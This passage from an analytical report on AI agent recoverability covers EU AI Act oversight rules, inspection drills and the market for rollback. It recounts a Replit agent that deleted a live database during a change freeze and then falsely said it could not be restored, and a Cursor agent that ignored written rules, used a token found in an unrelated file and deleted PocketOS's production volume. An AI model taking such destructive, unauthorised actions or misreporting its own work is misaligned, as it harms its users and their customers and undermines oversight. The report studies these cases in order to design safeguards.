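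Good measurements can justify relaxing a rule, as they did for aircraft diversion times, but regulators don't always wait for them. EASA asked for proof before it would allow the second pilot to be removed, but the UN allowed higher speeds after limited road experience. In San Francisco, thousands of successful crossings were little help in predicting what would happen if hundreds of cars needed help at once. An agent's success rate on separate tasks could be just as poor a guide to a failure that affects many agents at the same time.

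Who stood to lose from a failure doesn't explain why some rules held and others didn't. In every case, the people who could be hurt included passengers or members of the public who had no say in the design. The companies also risked losing money and customers, but that risk didn't stop Boeing from using a single sensor.

Ease of inspection is a more promising explanation. An inspector can count pilots or equipped miles of track, but the FAA relied on Boeing to describe MCAS accurately and on other organisations to keep honest training records. Under a recoverability requirement for agents, a regulator could test checkpoints by restoring some of them, but it would struggle to detect a gradual loosening of what counts as an acceptable outcome.

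When a rule applies to every company, none can gain an advantage by ignoring it. But the companies then share an interest in asking for a weaker rule or a later deadline, as the railroads did. One company may also have more to gain than its rivals from avoiding a particular safeguard, as Boeing did because of its contract with Southwest.

These cases can't show how often regulators give way, because they were chosen for being well documented and having different outcomes. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor. Fatal crashes and public failures leave more evidence than requests that a regulator quietly refuses or relaxations that never lead to an accident.

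## Do today's AI laws require agents to be recoverable?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring recoverability. From December 2027, it will require developers of certain AI systems to make sure people can stop those systems safely, but it won't require a fallback at the end of every executed segment. In the United States, six AI companies have signed a voluntary accord that doesn't mention fallbacks.

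### What happens when someone presses stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a system the act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

On a strict reading, this requires more than recoverability. If someone may press stop at any moment, a safe state must always be reachable, even halfway through a segment. The safety filter that Kim and colleagues describe imposes much the same condition on machines.

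But Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, and a weaker reading is much easier to satisfy. Suppose an employer's agent screens 400 job applications, emails each rejected candidate and deletes the application. After 200 rejections, a manager notices that the agent has misread a required qualification and presses stop. The agent sends no more emails, so it has arguably halted in a safe state. Yet the employer can't reconsider the 200 candidates without asking them to apply again. Under a recoverability requirement, the agent would have had to keep the applications and probably hold the emails until someone checked the list.

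Developers also only have to provide these controls "as appropriate and proportionate", and they can leave some oversight measures to the customer. A developer under commercial pressure could argue that keeping every application isn't proportionate for a cheap product.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A customer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed the match. Lawmakers could have written an equally specific rule for irreversible actions but did not.

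### Why a backup plan is optional

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and requires developers to take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Those measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so developers can use other measures instead.

A developer that adopts a fail-safe plan may still be unable to undo what its agent has done. The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes such plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when something abnormal happens or it goes outside set limits. Interrupting an agent would stop it from deleting more records but wouldn't restore those it had already deleted.

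Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, includes a section on redundancy and backup plans in its guide to Article 15. National guidance like this may encourage developers to prepare backups, but it can't make an optional measure compulsory.

| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Recoverability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| When a safe state must be available | When a person stops the system | At the end of every executed segment |
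| Fallback prepared in advance | Optional | Compulsory |
| Damage already done | People must be able to reverse the output, where appropriate | A fallback must lead to an acceptable condition |
| Agents covered | Those with a listed purpose or a safety function in certain products | All agents under the rule |

### Which agents count as high-risk

The act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under these guidelines, a system's classification depends on the purpose its developer intends, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change it. If several agents coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, authorities assess them as one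 system, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing the work between them.

The high-risk rules apply according to an agent's purpose, which doesn't reliably indicate whether its actions can be undone. An agent that moves a retailer's customer records to a new database or buys shares for an investor normally falls outside the rules, although it can do irreversible damage. An agent that only ranks job applicants is covered, although an employer can easily discard a ranking. Articles 14 and 15 would therefore do little to change the default settings of general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

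Customers can take on the developer's legal duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company that creates an agent to sift CVs may become its legal provider, even if someone else built the underlying model. The company then has to assess whether the system complies, document it and register it. It may not control the saved states of the tools it depends on, so it would need the original developer's cooperation to offer a working fallback.

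### Why the EU postponed the duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The text of Article 14 didn't change.

The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to member states that hadn't set up their supervisory authorities. According to its text, compliance without these in place would have cost much more than expected. The regulation also mentions competitiveness, but as a reason to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product rules.

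Companies had been more direct about competition. In July 2025, chief executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the EU's AI rules (Euronews, 2025). They included the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral. They argued that the rules jeopardised companies' ability to use AI "at the scale required by global competition" (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). Some of the pressure therefore came from companies that would use AI or build it into their products, as well as from those selling it.

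The Commission didn't agree to a general delay at that point, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. It proposed one in November. Cyprus Mail (2025) described the wider package as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. The law firm Slaughter and May linked the delay to intense business lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. In February 2026, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the pause necessary in *AI omnibus* (2026).

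In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. That figure covers all digital policy, not just this delay.

Competitiveness was clearly part of the case for postponement, but the standards were also late, which would have made the original date difficult even without lobbying. The companies' published complaints were about unclear and overlapping rules generally, and nobody appears to have singled out the stop button or backup plans. The episode is good evidence that competitive worries can help delay a whole body of safety law, but it does little to show that companies find these particular safeguards too expensive.

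The delay could last longer for products already on sale. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Many agents change too often for their developers to benefit for long. But adding a new fallback might count as a significant change, which could give a developer a reason to leave a weak design alone.

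### What the first technical standard covers

Technical standards could give "safe state" a precise meaning. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. As of May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three drafts available for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the other standards were still in preparation.

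The Commission announced the first finished standard on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it covers quality management under Article 17 of the act. It gives no presumption of compliance with Articles 14 or 15, so a developer still can't cite it as proof that an agent stops safely.

The people who write the later standards will have considerable influence over how much recovery the law requires in practice. They could define a safe state as one with a tested fallback, or simply as one in which the agent has stopped acting. Outsiders may struggle to follow that choice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about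 how these standards are made.

### What American companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which isn't legally enforceable. Under its main commitments, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

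None of these commitments concerns reversibility. The companies promise that their models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which limits what agents may do, and that the companies will fix any problems they find. If an agent deleted a customer's records, a company could keep the second promise by repairing the faulty control, without recovering the records.

The outside evaluator would check whether a company's controls work as intended. If a company had adopted a recoverability requirement, the evaluator could test it, but the accord doesn't oblige any company to adopt one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also doesn't cover the whole industry. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.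 Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The draft would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, industry objected, and the version he eventually signed allowed 30 days. The order concerned access to new models, not whether agents can undo their actions, but it shows how worry about a foreign rival can weaken even a voluntary measure.

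### Would one rule for all developers remove the pressure?

A rule that applies to all developers can remove the pressure from a direct rival. In the earlier example of two developers, each gained 2 by dropping the recoverability requirement. If every violation drew a fine of 3, each would do better to keep it. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the fine would have to be more than 4.

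The AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based (text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). A developer that moved abroad would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers.

Some developers would then sell the stricter version everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $300 million a year outside the EU and that selling the stricter version there would reduce this by 2%, or $6 million. If maintaining a separate version cost $10 million a year, the developer would make more money by selling the stricter version worldwide. If the reduction were 5%, or $15 million, it would make more by maintaining both versions.

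File checkpoints could well spread this way, because they are built into the software and barely slow it down. A requirement that users approve an email before the agent sends it is unlikely to, because it takes users' time and a developer can switch it off by country with a single setting. A large buyer, such as a government or a bank, could help recovery features spread too by refusing to buy agents that fail a restoration test, since a developer that has built the feature for one customer can sell it to others.

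Market access does less to protect the companies that buy agents. Suppose a European wholesaler and an Asian one compete for customers in Brazil. The European company's agent waits ten minutes for someone to approve each offer, while its rival's agent replies in seconds. The European company loses orders even though every developer selling in Europe follows the same rule, so it has a reason to lobby against the rule, much as the chief executives did in 2025.

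Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Recoverability depends mostly on the software around a model, so a company can use one to build an agent that lacks checkpoints or a delay on outgoing emails. A rule that applied only to the model's original developer would not cover that company. The AI Act partly avoids this gap by treating a company that builds an agent for a high-risk purpose as the provider. But regulators would have to find and inspect thousands of such companies instead of a few large developers.

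Customers can also switch off developers' safeguards, as many users of Claude Code did with approval prompts. If the law allows this, developers still have to compete on how easy it is to do. Banning every such setting would also rule out reasonable choices, such as skipping approval when an agent works on a disposable copy. Regulators could let customers turn off approvals but not checkpoints, which add almost no overhead in a well-designed sandbox.

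Finally, companies subject to the same rule can lobby together to weaken or delay it, as the American railroads did. A common rule moves some of the competitive pressure from product design into politics, where companies at least have to make their case to lawmakers.

### What an inspector could test

EU regulators will have some of the powers they need. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. Regulation 2026/1744 describes the office's powers to demand information, inspect companies on site and impose fines. The office could use these inspections to run restoration drills, in which an inspector deliberately causes damage and the company has to recover from it.

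The inspector might arrive without warning, because a company that knew the date could repair its backups the day before. The inspector might have an agent work on a copy of a customer database and then delete part of it. The company would have to restore the database within a stated time, and the inspector would compare the result with a separate copy. Other drills could cover failures that a simple restoration would miss.

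| What the inspector does | What fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Picks a checkpoint from early in a long run | The company keeps only recent checkpoints, which may already contain the error |
| Has a second user edit the same records before the rollback | The rollback erases other people's work |
| Presses stop at random moments | The agent halts with a task half done and no way to finish or undo it |
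| Has a test supplier refuse a cancellation | The fallback works only if an outside company agrees |
| Stops several hundred agents at once | The company has too few people to deal with them |

One successful drill is weak evidence that a fallback works. If a fallback fails 5% of the time, ten drills have only a 40% chance of revealing a failure. An inspector would need 59 drills for a 95% chance, and 299 if the fallback failed 1% of the time. Software can run that many drills automatically on databases in a sandbox. Refunds and cancelled orders are much harder to test, because a test supplier may be more cooperative than a real one. Drills also start from known damage, so they can't measure how often a company fails to notice an error until its checkpoints have expired.

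A developer could pass every drill and still relax the requirement by accepting worse outcomes. To detect this, an inspector could keep 200 past cases, each with the developer's decision on whether the final state was acceptable. Every year, the developer's staff would judge the cases again without seeing the earlier decisions. If they accepted 30 outcomes they had once rejected, the developer would have to explain what had changed.

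## Do buyers pay for agents whose actions can be undone?

Companies spend heavily on software that restores lost data, but there is little public evidence that they pay more for an AI agent because they can undo its actions. Several widely reported data deletions by AI agents since July 2025 have made the risk well known. In the two best-documented cases, the customer at first believed the data was gone but later got it back.

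### Replit's agent was wrong about its own rollback

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025). But the rollback worked, and Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack (2025), already listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that the agent had made up its answer and that Replit had since made it search the documentation.

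A recoverability requirement calls for a known fallback, and Lemkin's was no use to him until he discovered that it worked. A customer who believed the claim that it wouldn't work might have spent weeks rebuilding the database by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and pointed out that customers could restore a backup with one click (NDTV, 2025). Replit also began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improved its rollback and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

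### Why PocketOS's backups failed

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of its live database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

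Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced those rules. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token had permissions this broad. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed but admits that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

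When a customer deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, so a mistaken deletion could be undone. But the agent used an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately.

The backups failed because wiping a Railway volume deletes all its backups, according to a warning Crane quotes from Railway's documentation. Such backups let a customer return to an earlier version if an agent damages some records, but they don't protect against deletion of the whole volume. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

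Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Crane evidently didn't know about them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

### What PocketOS got back

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the three months of data since the old backup as permanently lost. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records "significant data loss". Both are consistent with Crane's original post, which he wrote while PocketOS was running on the old backup.

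Railway then restored the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery that Sunday, and that both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. These later accounts are more reliable because Crane had already contacted lawyers and had no obvious reason to hide a remaining loss.

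The recovery couldn't undo the disruption. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Cooper says his team restored the data within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane, but PocketOS had already waited more than 30 hours by then. A buyer comparing fallbacks therefore needs to know who can start the recovery and how quickly they will respond, as well as whether a copy exists. Crane called on companies to publish commitments on recovery times.

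### The television season that had to be edited again

In October 2026, the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. The raw footage survived, but the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

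TV4 disputes the agent's role. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said that it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that, according to its investigation, the cause was human error at Mastiff "and not AI". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of the investigation private, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

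TV4 agrees that Mastiff's backup failed, regardless of who deleted the files. One of Aftonbladet's sources put the loss at several hundred days of work. The case is weak evidence about AI agents, but it illustrates what a company may lose by relying on a backup that doesn't work.

### What the recovery products can restore

Rubrik, an American company that sells backup and security software, announced Agent Rewind on 12 August 2025, less than a month after the Replit incident. According to Rubrik (2025), the product records an agent's actions and traces each change to the prompt, plan or tool that led to it. The customer can then restore the affected data from snapshots that nobody can alter.

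Agent Rewind covers files, databases, configurations and code repositories, using snapshots from systems that Rubrik's Agent Cloud already monitors. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside the customer's own systems are harder to undo.

In its announcement of Agent Rewind, Rubrik describes much of the product in the future tense and warns that unreleased features may never become available. Rubrik also quotes the head of information security at a research company, who calls the product the answer he had been waiting for. Rubrik chose that endorsement, so it is better evidence of how Rubrik wanted to sell the product than of how many customers wanted it.

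Ordinary backup services, such as those Rubrik and its competitor Commvault sell, can restore data no matter who damaged it. Agent Rewind also records which changes the agent made, and this should help a customer reverse them without discarding other people's work. The table compares it with other ways of recovering from an agent's mistake.

| Product | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
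| Claude Code's checkpoints | Files the agent changed with its editing tools | Changes made through shell commands |
| Replit's rollback | Code, database changes and the conversation with the agent | Messages and payments that have already gone out |
| Railway's delayed deletion | A deleted volume and its backups, for 48 hours | Wrong data written to a volume that still exists |
| Rubrik's Agent Rewind | Files, databases, configurations and repositories with snapshots | Systems without snapshots, and most outside actions |
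| A separate backup | Data as it was when the last copy was made | Everything that changed afterwards |

All of these products restore the buyer's own data, and none can recall a sent email. This fits the prediction that buyers would mainly want protection for themselves, although files are also much easier to restore than emails are to recall.

For outside actions, some buyers accept a delay instead. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew that one client wanted its agent to schedule sales meetings quickly but agreed to have it ask employees to confirm the proposed meeting. For a cleaning company, Combs added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store, where an employee can reject any that would overwrite a good record. This evidence covers only two clients, both described by the consultant who did the work.

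### How strong is the evidence that buyers want this?

Advertising rollback costs a company little, so an advertisement is weaker evidence of demand than a customer who pays extra for rollback or leaves a developer that lacks it. The table lists the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What exists | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Rubrik promises to undo agents' mistakes | Rubrik expects the promise to attract buyers |
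| Product launches | Agent Rewind, and changes by Replit and Railway after their incidents | Companies considered recovery worth some engineering work |
| Survey answers | 82% of managers in an EY survey said handling agents would make their role more challenging | Managers are worried, but the result doesn't show what they would pay for |
| Contract terms | Replit offered a refund, and Crane asked for published recovery times | Customers want commitments, but neither example is a contractual duty to restore data |
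| Insurance conditions | Neither Crane nor Railway mentions an insurer | Nothing either way |
| Prices paid | A large US airline added Rubrik's Agent Cloud | Some buyers pay, but the product still earns little |
| Customers lost | Neither Lemkin nor Crane publicly gave up on agents | No sign so far that the incidents drove these buyers away |

Contracts and insurance policies could provide good evidence of whether buyers pay for recoverability, but companies seldom publish them. A developer might promise to restore a customer's data within four hours or pay compensation. An insurer might charge less if a company shows that it has tested its backups. Either term would put a price on recoverability, and some private agreements may include one.

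Rubrik's sales are the best public evidence of what buyers pay. In March 2026, Blocks and Files' *Rubrik cashes in on cyber-resilience* reported that its chief executive, Bipul Sinha, thought protecting customers from AI failures could become the company's third $100 million business. By the end of October, Rubrik's subscriptions brought in $1.78 billion a year, according to MarketBeat's *Rubrik Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, an automatically written summary of an investor call. A $100 million business would be 5.6% of that.

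Rubrik doesn't seem close to that figure. Its chief financial officer, Kiran Choudary, said Agent Cloud's contribution remained small, though a promising number of customers who tried it had gone on to pay. Agent Cloud also monitors agents and restricts what they can do, so customers may care more about those features than about rollback. The airline bought it together with protection for its code on GitHub, which makes it even harder to tell how much rollback was worth to it.

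Rubrik's recurring revenue grew by about $118 million in a single quarter. Companies pay for recovery, but Sinha attributed the growing need to faster cyberattacks. A company that already buys protection against cyberattacks may see little reason to pay more to protect itself from its own agent.

Crane's reaction to the PocketOS incident offers a little evidence about lost customers. Before the data was restored, he advised readers to reconsider using Railway. Afterwards, he said he had always loved its service and wanted to help improve it. The recovery may have kept him as a customer, and it improved what he said about Railway in public. Crane also told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but he didn't say whether that included Cursor. Lemkin welcomed Replit's changes but thought such tools weren't yet ready for many commercial uses.

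Both customers got their data back, so their reactions can't show what happens when recovery fails. Their posts also drew a lot of attention, which may have encouraged Replit and Railway to treat them unusually well.

A developer could measure demand directly by selling the same agent with and without rollback. If 1,000 customers pay $20 a month and 300 accept an offer of rollback for another $2, at least 30% of customers value it at $2 or more. The developer could see whether that share rises after a well-publicised accident and falls again once people forget. The test would miss customers who want rollback but assume the agent already has it. Crane apparently made a similar assumption about his backups. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

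### When another company sells the recovery

Buyers can get recovery from a company other than the agent's developer. After the PocketOS incident, Railway, which hosts the data, made the same deletion reversible; Cursor and Anthropic did not make that change. Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface, including deletions of backups, by 48 hours. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

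Another Railway customer, sungkhum, asked on the company's forum whether it would change the arrangement that had made the deletion worse (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). One user had already added a separate backup to their own project. If buyers add their own backups, built-in rollback saves them less, and by the break-even condition they should accept a smaller tax for it. The agent's developer can then leave it out without losing many sales.

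Buyers can be better off getting backups from a separate company than from the agent's developer. A backup company's product can work with agents from several developers, so a customer can change agents without changing backup systems. The company can also store its copies where the agent can't access them. Its reputation depends on restoring data, while an agent's developer may be judged mainly on how many tasks the agent finishes.

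A separate backup system usually doesn't track which segments of its work an agent has executed. Suppose a shop takes 60 orders an hour and copies its database at midnight. If an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the shop can restore the midnight copy but loses 17 hours of orders, or 1,020. If the agent had saved a checkpoint ten minutes before the deletion, the shop would have only ten orders to reconstruct. The shop could pay for more frequent copies, but the agent's developer can time them better because its software controls when each segment ends.

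Backup companies are also poorly placed to hold back outside effects before they happen, because a company that only takes snapshots sees an email only after it has been sent. A thriving backup market would therefore relieve developers of pressure to restore files and databases, but it would do little about emails and payments.

Splitting the work between companies also makes it easier for each to blame the others. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, although he also fixed Railway's interface. A small company that buys its agent, model and storage from different suppliers may find that each expects someone else to provide the fallback. Large companies are more likely to have staff who check this, and customers that each pay Rubrik at least $100,000 a year account for 89% of its subscription revenue.

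A recoverability requirement could let an agent's developer rely on backups built by others, provided the agent confirms that a working backup exists before it deletes anything and stops if it finds none. Backup companies could keep selling recovery, while the developer would remain responsible for checking it. The check would add little delay in a well-run company, but it would stop the agent from working for customers who haven't set up a backup, and those customers might switch to a less cautious agent.

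### What payment cards suggest

Payment cards are a useful comparison because people can now use them with little fear of losing money to a thief. American law limits cardholders' losses, and the card networks advertise more protection than the law requires.

In 1970, Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act to cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. A card issuer that wants the cardholder to pay has to prove that the use was authorised. About three decades later, Visa and Mastercard began to promise that cardholders would pay nothing for most unauthorised purchases, subject to conditions.

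Suppose a thief spends $1,000 on a stolen credit card. The law limits the cardholder's loss to $50 and shifts the other $950, or 95%, to the issuer. The network's promise covers the remaining $50.

The market adds more protection for debit cards, which fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing it's missing can lose up to $50. One who waits longer can lose up to $500, or more if they ignore their bank statements for over 60 days. A promise of zero liability can be worth ten times as much to a debit customer who reports late as to a credit customer. Banks earn money when people use their cards, so they have a commercial reason to make people feel safe using them.

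It's hard to know whether the networks would have made these promises without the law. By then, issuers had been paying for most credit card fraud for decades and had a strong reason to detect it quickly. Extending the protection would have cost them much less than starting from nothing. Competition may have added to a protection that the law had established, but this history doesn't show that competition would have created one.

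Card law wouldn't fit agents well. It protects people when someone uses their card without authority, while an agent normally works with its customer's permission and passwords. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume used a valid token, and Railway's system treated the request like one from any other program. A law for agents would have to cover actions that the customer didn't ask for but gave the agent the means to take. Money is also easier to replace than records. A bank can credit an account with exactly what a thief took, but paying a car rental company won't restore its lost reservations.

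Most buyers of agents for work are also businesses, which American law often expects to protect themselves. Even the $50 cap doesn't always cover them, since a business that gets cards from one issuer for ten or more employees can agree to bear more of the loss.

Still, a similar cap could give developers a reason to build fallbacks that buyers don't ask for. Suppose an agent causes a $10,000 loss once in 20,000 tasks, and the law makes the developer pay everything above $500. The developer's expected cost is $9,500 / 20,000, or 47.5 cents per task. If a fallback reduces the loss by 80%, to $2,000, the developer pays only $1,500, or 7.5 cents per task on average. The fallback would save the developer 40 cents per task, so it is worth building if it costs less than that. The customer wouldn't need to know the error rate or compare recovery features.

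A cap would work less well if the developer couldn't pay. Most card issuers are banks, which must hold capital against losses. A new company selling cheap agents could skip the fallback, undercut its rivals for a few years and go bankrupt after its first large claim.
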